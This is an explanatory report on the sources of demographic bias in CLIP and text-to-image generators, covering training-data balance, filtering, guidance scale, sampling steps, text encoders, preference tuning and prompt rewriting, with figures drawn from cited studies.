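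The two collections differ in content as well as size. LAION's creators kept only pictures that matched their captions well enough by CLIP's score, and they lowered the minimum from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger collection. *Into the LAION's Den*, an audit, found that hateful content increased by nearly 12%. Some of the change in the models could therefore come from the larger collection's content rather than its size.

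In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) compared OpenCLIP models, an open version of CLIP, on the same two collections. They measured how much more often a model applied a label to one group than to another. If it labels 12% of one group and 8% of another as criminals, the score is (12 − 8) ÷ 8, or 0.5. In their results, bias rose with the larger collection in only 14 of 24 comparisons, although they write that every measure of bias got worse.

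The pattern is clearer for crime, where bias rose in six of eight comparisons. In the larger model, the average racial gap for crime labels rose from 2.76 to 4.02 on one set of pictures and from 2.18 to 4.64 on another. But the model applied these labels to only about 3% of pictures in the first set, so a few changed labels can move the score a lot.

Changing the source of the data can matter just as much, even when the amount stays the same. Al Sahili and colleagues compared OpenAI's original CLIP models with LAION models of the same designs, all trained on 400 million pairs. On one set of faces, the larger design had a gender gap for crime labels of 0.23 with OpenAI's data and 2.18 with LAION's. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues compared 131 models trained on 26 datasets and found that pretraining data predicts intrinsic bias.

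More data can teach a model stereotypes it would otherwise miss. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* tested 43 CLIP models for the impressions people form from faces. Human-like impressions of qualities a face can't show, such as trustworthiness, appeared only in models trained on the largest dataset. These associations are presumably weak in the data, so a model needs many examples to learn them.

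Multilingual models provide some evidence on the other side. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) found the largest gender and racial skews in Hindi and Xhosa, the languages with the fewest captions. A shortage of captions may make a model rely on crude associations. But the study also found amplified stereotypes in Spanish and French, which have plenty of captions, and suggests that their grammatical gender contributes. Languages differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of the amount of data.

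### What balancing fixed in CLIP, and what it did not

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, trained more than 150 CLIP models to test balancing directly. They distinguish two kinds of bias in data:

representation bias = largest value of |target share of a group − its actual share|

association bias = largest value of |P(occupation | group) − P(occupation | everyone else)|

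In the invented collection, the representation bias, which concerns overall share, is 30 percentage points if the target is 50% for each group. The association bias is 10 points, because cleaners make up 15% of B's pictures and 5% of A's. It is measured here as a difference instead of a ratio.

The researchers wrote a program that selected about 90% of a large web collection so that men and women were equally common and neither gender was associated with particular occupations. The program only dropped pictures, so the balanced collection could not contain more pictures of women engineers than the original. Any improvement therefore can't come from having more of them. Some pictures did appear twice in training to make up for the dropped ones, but this increase was small.

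To measure the effect on representation, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues compared the probabilities that each model gave to "man" and "woman" for 8,000 assorted pictures. A model should favour neither word when a picture shows no evidence of gender. Training on more of the original data did not reduce the models' preference for one word, but balancing the data did. Using balanced data for only the last 10% of training had a large effect. Balancing the data early in training and then returning to the original data largely undid the benefit.

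Associations between gender and occupation changed more slowly. Longer training on the original data strengthened them, and training on balanced data weakened them in proportion to its length, whether it came first or last. Developers can therefore correct an overall preference with a short final round of training, but balancing the data from the start weakens associations most. The weighting method in *Imbalance in Balance* also worked better when used from the start, although it addressed a different problem.

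Strong associations remained even when the data was balanced throughout training. In a further test, the researchers trained two models on ten billion examples each, but balanced the data for only one. They showed each model a picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a given occupation. The table shows how much more often each model chose one gender than the other, for the occupation with the widest gap.

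| Test pictures | Original data (points) | Balanced data (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

A gap of 29.9 points means the model chose one gender about 65% of the time and the other about 35%. Balancing removed between 12% and 28% of the widest gap. Balanced models in the main experiment still distinguished men from women about as well as the others did, so balancing did not reduce the gap by making the models unable to recognise gender.

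Indirect associations may explain much of the remaining bias. A collection can show equal numbers of men and women as pilots and still lead a model to connect pilots with men, because cockpits look like machinery, which appears with men in other pictures. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tried to prevent this by also balancing gender across related concepts such as "computer" and "briefcase". This reduced the overall preference for one gender but made balancing occupations less effective, probably because the program could not satisfy so many conditions at once. The balanced model in the table used this longer list of concepts, so balancing occupations alone might have reduced the gaps further.

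This is the best evidence that stereotypes in data cause some of a model's bias, but it covers only gender and only CLIP. It is relevant to generators because the first versions of Stable Diffusion used CLIP's text encoder, and Kuchlous and colleagues showed that an encoder can pass on a stereotype even when the generator's training pictures are balanced. A developer who balanced the pictures but reused an old encoder might therefore see less improvement than expected.

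Captions can also keep the bias in place after the pictures are balanced. In the earlier example of 100 engineers, captions left out gender three times as often for men as for women. If a developer balanced the pictures but kept that pattern in the captions, a generator that reproduced its data would still draw women only 25% of the time when asked for "an engineer". Alabdulmohsin and colleagues reduced this problem by balancing gender in the words as well as in the pictures.

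### How a filter removed women from DALL-E 2's data

While preparing the training data for DALL-E 2, OpenAI accidentally made it less balanced. The company used automatic filters to remove violent and sexual pictures before training, according to its 2022 report *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*. To check the filters, it trained two versions of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one on the original data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the first version drew mostly men, and the second drew men almost exclusively.

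The filters had reduced the number of captions containing "woman" by 14% and those containing "man" by 6%. To explain the difference, OpenAI suggested that the original collection may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the filters may have misclassified harmless pictures of women. If the first explanation is right, a stereotype in the pictures made women scarcer, because the filters removed the pictures that carried it.

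The loss of women overall seems too small to explain the change in the generated CEOs. The filters reduced the odds of "woman" against "man" by about 9%. If women had been a quarter of the CEOs in the data and the filters had reduced their odds by the same amount, their share would have fallen only to 23.4%. The filters may have removed pictures of women CEOs much more often than pictures of women in general, or the model may have amplified a small change in the data. The change in the generated CEOs could also be partly chance, since OpenAI did not say how many pictures it compared.

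OpenAI then reweighted the filtered data. It trained a simple classifier to estimate whether a picture came from the original or the filtered collection, and multiplied the picture's influence on training by

weight = P(original | picture) ÷ P(filtered | picture)

A picture with an 80% probability of coming from the original collection gets a weight of 4. Such pictures resemble the ones the filter tended to remove, so the extra weight compensates for the missing ones. With these weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" came within about 1% of their original values. When OpenAI trained the filtered model further with the weights, its pictures became much more like those of the unfiltered model.

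Reweighting corrected the filter's damage without restoring any pictures, so the filtered collection must still have had enough women for the model to learn from. The filter had reduced their influence relative to men's. But the weights only returned the data to its original mix, and with that mix the model still produced mostly men for "a ceo". The weights also changed overall shares and associations together, so we can't tell from this case which of the two mattered more.

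For DALL-E 3, OpenAI restored pictures that its broad filters had wrongly removed, by loosening those filters and adding narrower ones for the worst material. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), this enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against women. But the people the model drew by default were still disproportionately White, young and female.

### Generators retrained on different people

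Few researchers can rebalance the data of a leading generator. According to *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026), methods that change a model's training are effective but often costly, and they require access to the training data or the model's parameters. Most of the direct evidence therefore comes from fine-tuning, in which researchers train a finished open model a little further.

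In *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems* (2023), Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues at the company Runway fine-tuned image generators on artificial pictures. They made these pictures from prompts that combined ethnicities, genders, professions and age groups in many ways. The fine-tuned models produced more women and more people with darker skin, and the researchers' measure of fairness improved by 150% for skin tone and 97.7% for gender. These percentages don't show how close the models came to an even mix.

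A generator made the fine-tuning pictures from prompts that named the groups, so it could already draw at least many of the combinations on request. For those combinations, fine-tuning changed how often people from each group appeared by default more than it taught a model what they look like. We would expect this if the original data had enough pictures of each group but in the wrong proportions.

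*Training Unbiased Diffusion Models From Biased Dataset* (2024) used far fewer pictures. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion for the word "nurse" with about 50 reference pictures and a method that gives more weight to what the original data under-represents. The original model drew only women for the prompt, and the fine-tuned one drew a male nurse.

This is a single illustration, with no count of how often men appeared. The fifty pictures are very unlikely to have added something missing from a web collection, because Seshadri and colleagues' sample of 500 nurses from LAION already included about 56 men. The fine-tuning more likely worked because it concentrated training on a few pictures with a different mix.

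In a comparison across four occupations, *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found that fine-tuning Stable Diffusion worked very well for correcting gender and race bias but poorly for age bias.

### Changing the mix without adding pictures

Scarcity could also explain the success of a method like that of Esposito and colleagues. Combining every group with every profession breaks the associations between them, but it also adds pictures of every rare combination, such as women engineers and Black judges. If generators fail because they have too few such pictures, adding them should produce the same improvement.

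Maluleke and colleagues separated the two explanations by changing only the shares of Black and White faces. The equivalent test for stereotypes would change only an association, such as the one between a group and a job. In the invented collection, a researcher could replace half the pictures of A bosses with pictures of A people doing something else. Group B would still have 100 bosses and make up 20% of all the people, but its share of the bosses would rise from 11.1% to 20%.

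This design also avoids the extra training that was a problem in *Imbalance in Balance*. The collection would stay the same size, so a generator would train on B bosses exactly as often as before. If it then drew about 20% of bosses as B, neither the number of B pictures nor B's overall share could explain the result.

The researcher could train a second generator on ten times as many pictures, in the original proportions. It would have 1,000 B bosses in its training data, but they would still be 11.1% of all bosses. If a shortage of examples caused the skew, the second generator should draw B bosses more often than the original. If the association caused it, the second generator should draw them about as rarely as before, though perhaps with better faces.

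## Bias that comes from the model and the product, not the data

An image generator can draw more or fewer women without any change to its training data. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "a portrait photo of a lawyer". When they raised the number of steps the program took to remove noise from the image from 6 to 250, the share of lawyers who were men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so the odds of getting a woman fell by about three quarters.

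Results like this suggest a third explanation for demographic bias: part of it arises after developers have finalized the training data. It could come from the settings used to generate a picture, the text encoder, later tuning to suit people's tastes, or software that rewrites prompts before they reach the model. If so, even a perfect audit of the training pictures would not predict which people appear in the finished product's pictures.

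### What guidance enlarges

Most diffusion models use classifier-free guidance to make pictures match their prompts. At each step the network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt (ε_c) and once without it (ε₀), and the program exaggerates the difference:

ε = ε₀ + w × (ε_c − ε₀)

The user or developer chooses the guidance scale, *w*. At 1, the program uses the estimate with the prompt unchanged. Higher values push the picture towards whatever distinguishes pictures with that caption from pictures in general. The pictures then follow the prompt more closely but vary less, as faces from a GAN do under truncation.

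Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give an idealised description of the result. A picture *x* appears with a probability proportional to p(x) × p(c | x)^w, where p(x) is how common the picture is and p(c | x) is how likely it is to have the caption *c*. Suppose a person's group were the only thing in a picture that affected its caption. The odds of group B against group A would then be

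(P(B) / P(A)) × (P(c | B) / P(c | A))^w

This is the share ratio multiplied by the association ratio, as in the first section, except that guidance raises the association ratio to the power *w*. In the invented collection, where B makes up 20% of the people, the shares would change as follows.

| Guidance scale | B's share of bosses | B's share of cleaners | B's share for a word with no association |
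|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 11.1% | 42.9% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 69.2% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 87.1% | 20.0% |

Guidance enlarges the association between group and job. This usually enlarges the majority, as it does for bosses, but among cleaners it turns B from a minority into a large majority. Guidance has no effect on the share ratio. If captions name one group more often than the other, guidance enlarges that difference too.

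Real models shift much less than this. A desk or an office also makes the caption "boss" more likely, so the person's group matters less than the formula assumes.

Guidance can even make a majority trait less common. Roos and colleagues trained a small model on pictures of the digits 0 to 9, where each digit had its own background colour in 90% of its pictures. Strong guidance pushed the colours away from the average of all the pictures, which was grey. Digits whose usual colour was one such as red or green appeared on it more often than in the training data, but the 9, whose usual colour was grey, never appeared on grey.

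Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, tested the effect on celebrity faces. They used an older form of guidance, in which a separate classifier judges how well the unfinished picture fits the request. As they varied the guidance scale, women's share of the pictures changed by 20.6 percentage points for "smiling", which is weakly linked to gender in the training photographs, and by 39.2 points for "blond hair", which is strongly linked. They then retrained the classifier so that its scores had nearly the same distribution for men and women. The changes fell to 3.5 and 12.4 points, although the generator and its training data stayed the same.

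### How much guidance shifts finished generators

Kim and colleagues also used three text-to-image models to generate faces of people in 33 occupations, at five guidance scales each. For FLUX.2, a model from 2025, women's share of the faces for an occupation differed by an average of 15.9 percentage points between the scale that produced the most women and the one that produced the fewest. The scales ran from 1 to 5, and the default is 4.

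Stronger guidance favoured men more than women. The comparison of low and high guidance scales covered 25 occupations with US workforce figures, using four wordings for each. In occupations where most workers are men, stronger guidance raised FLUX.2's share of men for 96.2% of the prompts. In occupations where most workers are women, it raised the share of women for only 39.6%. Where the shares rose, the average increase was 18.2 points for men and 13.1 points for women.

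This may be because, in the formula, guidance moves a prompt's results away from the model's overall mix of people, which Kim and colleagues infer leans towards women. They estimate that guidance in FLUX.2 would keep women's share steady only for a prompt that already produced about 63% women. If a prompt produced 55% women, more guidance would therefore lower their share, even though they were the majority.

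To counteract this, the researchers adjusted the prompt-free estimate separately for each occupation. This reduced the average change on FLUX.2 from 15.9 to 8.4 points, with little effect on picture quality. At the worst guidance scale for each occupation, women's share was on average 44.3 points from an even split before the correction and 36.0 points after it. Guidance therefore explains part of the imbalance, but most of it remained. Some of the remainder may match the training data, which are not evenly split.

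A debiased model that looks balanced in a published test may not stay balanced when a user changes the guidance scale. Kim and colleagues tested a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had retrained for fairness at the default scale of 7.5. When they changed the scale, women's share moved by 19.3 points on average.

### Steps, added noise and faster models

In Roos and colleagues' small models, the number of generation steps affected the bias only when the program added fresh random noise between steps. More steps and more added noise both increased the bias, but only if the noise was added while the model was determining the biased feature. In the images of coloured digits, the background colour became recognisable early, while the picture was still very noisy.

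The researchers suggest that most routes from noise to a finished picture lead to the common type, so a random jump is more likely to land on one of those routes than to leave one. They also suspect that using few steps causes small numerical errors that lead the model to rarer pictures. Neither idea has direct proof, and Stable Diffusion's bias rose with the number of steps even without added noise.

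In the pictures of lawyers, an automatic quality score soon stopped improving as the steps increased, while the share of men kept rising. Developers might therefore reduce the bias slightly by using fewer steps, without making the pictures worse. But the skew was extreme at every setting, and even the most favourable one gave about 95% men. The figure for 250 steps rests on 673 pictures, only about nine of which showed women.

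Many developers instead make generation faster through distillation, in which they train a "student" model to do in a few steps what a slower "teacher" does in many. In the benchmark by Luo and colleagues, SDXL had a default score of 89.3%, while its students SDXL Turbo, LCM-SDXL and SDXL Lightning scored between 85.8% and 87.8%. These scores look close, but the scale is compressed. For two groups that should be equally common, 89.3% corresponds to a majority of about 89%, and 85.8% to a majority of about 99%. (The real scores average over sex, race and age, so this is only an illustration.)

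Luo and colleagues conclude that distillation sacrifices demographic accuracy for speed. All three students were also worse than SDXL at drawing the group a prompt named, so they may have lost some general ability. Guidance is another possible cause, since developers often use it in distillation and a student may learn from pictures in which guidance has already strengthened the associations. Because Luo and colleagues tested finished models rather than training the students themselves, they cannot separate these effects from differences in the distillation data.

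### What the text encoder adds

The text encoder can introduce an association that is absent from the generator's own training pictures, as Kuchlous and colleagues showed using balanced pictures of nurses and philosophers. Developers often reuse an encoder from another company, and its training data may be private. For example, anyone could examine the LAION pictures used to train the first versions of Stable Diffusion, but not the data used to train its CLIP text encoder.

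Kim and colleagues showed how sensitive a finished generator is to these numbers. To correct the bias, they shifted only the numbers that represent the empty prompt, in the direction from "female" to "male". The program subtracts the prompt-free estimate during guidance, so this shift pushed the pictures the opposite way, towards women. For FLUX.2, the gender mix that guidance leaves unchanged moved from 63% women to 50%.

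The researchers made this change deliberately, so it does not measure how much bias an ordinary encoder adds. Measuring that would require training the same generator twice on the same pictures, with encoders that had learned from different text. Among finished systems, Kolors is the closest case. Nearly half the people it drew for "person" were women when the prompt was in English, but hardly any were when it was in Chinese. Its Chinese captions may also have contributed to this difference.

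### Tuning a generator to suit people's tastes

After the main training, developers often tune a generator so that people like its pictures more. People can't judge every picture, so developers use scoring programs called reward models, which learn from people's choices between pictures and include the widely used PickScore, ImageReward and HPS. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) notes that developers use reward models to tune generators, steer individual pictures, filter training data and compare finished models.

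The same paper argues that attractive faces skew the scores. If tuning rewards attractive faces, it may also make people look younger, whatever the prompt. When Luo and colleagues asked for "an attractive person", at least 99% of the people looked 30 or younger in each of the five models they give figures for.

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested how raising an image's score changes the apparent race of the person in it. They searched for starting noise from which three fast generators would draw, for example, an Asian woman for "a photo of a doctor". They then adjusted the noise to raise the score, keeping the prompt the same. Of the people who did not look White at the start, 89.2% looked White at the end with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP, which can also serve as a scorer. People who looked White at the start nearly always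 still looked White at the end.

When the program lowered the score instead, people who were not White mostly stayed non-White, so altering the noise does not always turn people White. But this method pushes the score of a single picture much harder than ordinary tuning would. The researchers also used CLIP to label race, and HPS is built on CLIP, so the race labels and HPS scores may share some errors.

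The scores can also change how a person looks when the prompt names the group, and counting men and women would not detect this change. With PickScore, the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

It is less clear that scorers give higher scores to lighter skin itself. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, lightened and darkened the skin in 210 real photographs. Two of four scorers rated the unaltered picture above both the lighter and darker versions. On generated faces, one of these two had seemed to score darker skin much higher. The result does not refute Abdel Magid and colleagues, because racial appearance also includes hair and facial features. But they compared scores on matched pictures that include artificial faces, and scores on such faces can evidently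 mislead.

### The same generator tuned with different scorers

The clearest test of tuning used a video generator. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tuned separate copies of it with different scoring programs. They asked each copy for people of seven named ethnicities doing 42 activities, such as baking or driving, without stating their gender. The percentages below are calculated from the gender scores they report.

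| Version of the generator | Scorer's preference | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---:|
| Before tuning | None used | 90% |
| Tuned with HPSv2.0 | Men, strongly | 96% |
| Tuned with HPSv2.1 | Women, slightly | 61% |
| Tuned with PickScore | Women, slightly | 69% |
| Tuned with a scorer built to prefer men | Men, very strongly | 98% |
| Tuned with a scorer built to prefer women | Women, strongly | 65% |

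Every copy started from the same generator, so the original training data can't explain the differences between them. Each copy changed in the direction its scorer favored, but the size of the change didn't match the strength of the scorer's bias. Tuning with HPSv2.1, which slightly favors women, moved the generator further than tuning with the scorer built to favor them, so something else in the tuning must also affect the size of the change.

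Tuning had much less effect on race. Cai and colleagues report that both versions of HPS reduced the over-representation of White people for prompts that named no ethnicity. However, their figures are consistent only if they compared each group's share with an equal split among the groups that appeared. Fewer groups appeared after tuning, which raised the equal share. On that reading, White people made up 89% of the people before tuning, 87% with HPSv2.0 and 93% with HPSv2.1.

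These scorers also learned their preferences from data. In the data used to train HPSv2.0, people chose pictures of men more often for 18 of the 26 activities that had enough comparisons. In the data used to train PickScore, people chose pictures of women more often for 11 of 18 such activities. So although tuning adds new bias to the generator, that bias may still come from stereotypes in people's choices.

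Scoring programs can also affect which pictures a generator trains on. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) examined the program that LAION's creators used to select attractive pictures. At a strict threshold, the program was more likely to keep pictures whose captions mentioned women, Hindus or Christians, and more likely to drop those that mentioned men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims. A count of the full collection would not reflect these changes to the training data.

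### Prompts that users never see

In February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people after it drew Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from the Second World War. Google said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. On that account, the error came from the tuning rather than from many photographs of such soldiers in the training data.

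One way to produce such a range is to rewrite the prompt. A user types "a doctor", and a language model changes it to "a South Asian woman doctor" before sending it to the image generator. OpenAI's system card for DALL-E 3 describes a similar step, in which ChatGPT rewrites prompts to give people specific attributes. The picture then depends on the language model's choices and on how well the generator follows a prompt that names a group, so it is weak evidence of whom the generator would have drawn for "a doctor".

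*Ethical-Lens* (Cai, Yin and colleagues, 2024) shows how much an add-on for open models can change without altering the image generator. A language model revised the prompts, and a second program checked the finished pictures and edited people's appearance where needed. An AI model then rated how uneven the results were, with lower scores meaning more balance.

| System | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
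| SDXL | 0.840 | 0.858 | 0.940 |
| SDXL with Ethical-Lens | 0.196 | 0.406 | 0.571 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.332 | 0.497 | 0.838 |

An auditor who saw only the pictures might think that SDXL with Ethical-Lens was trained on far more balanced data than SDXL alone. DALL-E 3's lower scores could likewise come from its data, its tuning or its rewritten prompts.

Newer products do not necessarily produce more diverse pictures. In Balestri's tests, Gemini and GPT Image drew almost only White faces for prompts such as "a person". If software was rewriting those prompts to vary race, it had little effect. But rewriting could still have contributed to how GPT Image's gender split changed with the prompt's wording. To rule that out, a researcher would need the exact text the image model received.

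### Opposite skews for "rich" and "poor"

If the training data linked neither "rich" nor "poor" with any group, the association ratio would be 1 for both words. Because 1 raised to any power is still 1, guidance in the simple formula would leave the groups' odds at the share ratio for both words, however high the scale. Guidance could therefore enlarge opposite skews for "rich" and "poor", but not create them.

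Kim and colleagues prove more generally that, in the idealised description, guidance leaves the groups' odds unchanged if the pictures of each group fit the prompt equally well across the whole range of fit, not just on average. Suppose every picture of A fits "rich" moderately, while half the pictures of B fit it twice as well and the other half not at all. The averages are equal, so there is no association in the sense of the first section, but raising the guidance scale from 1 to 2 would double B's odds.

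Guidance could therefore create a skew that a count of the training pictures would not predict. But to produce opposite skews, the range of fit would have to differ between the groups in one direction for "rich" and in the other for "poor", which would itself be a difference in how the data portray the groups. Experiments with steps and added noise have not produced opposite skews from neutral data either. Roos and colleagues' training sets all already contained an association.

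The text encoder, the scorer and the prompt rewriter can each bring in associations from their own training data. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that VQAScore, a program that judges how well a picture matches its prompt, ranked White people highest for favourable descriptions and much lower for unfavourable ones. Tuning with VQAScore could therefore teach a generator to show White people more often for favourable descriptions and less often for unfavourable ones, even if its original training pictures had neither skew. The researchers measured only the scores, so this remains a prediction.

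HPS and ImageReward, by contrast, ranked White people highest even for words such as "dishonest". Tuning with either could make a generator draw more White people for every prompt, which would look the same as the effect of having too few pictures of other groups. So a skew that appears across all prompts in a finished product is not good evidence that its training data had too few pictures of those groups.

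Researchers could learn more from an open model that nobody has tuned on preferences, by asking for "a rich person" and "a poor person" at several guidance scales. Taking logarithms of the simple formula gives

log odds = log(share ratio) + w × log(association ratio)

At a scale of 0, the prompt has no effect and the program draws from the model's overall mix, so the odds should be the same for both words. As the scale rises, the odds should not change if scarcity alone causes the bias, but should move apart if associations cause it.

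Kim and colleagues estimate that the overall mix is about 61% women in Stable Diffusion 3 and 63% in FLUX.2. Yet in their results for occupations, stronger guidance usually made both models draw more men in jobs where men are the majority. If the estimate is right, an overall shortage of women can't be why these models draw so few women in those jobs.
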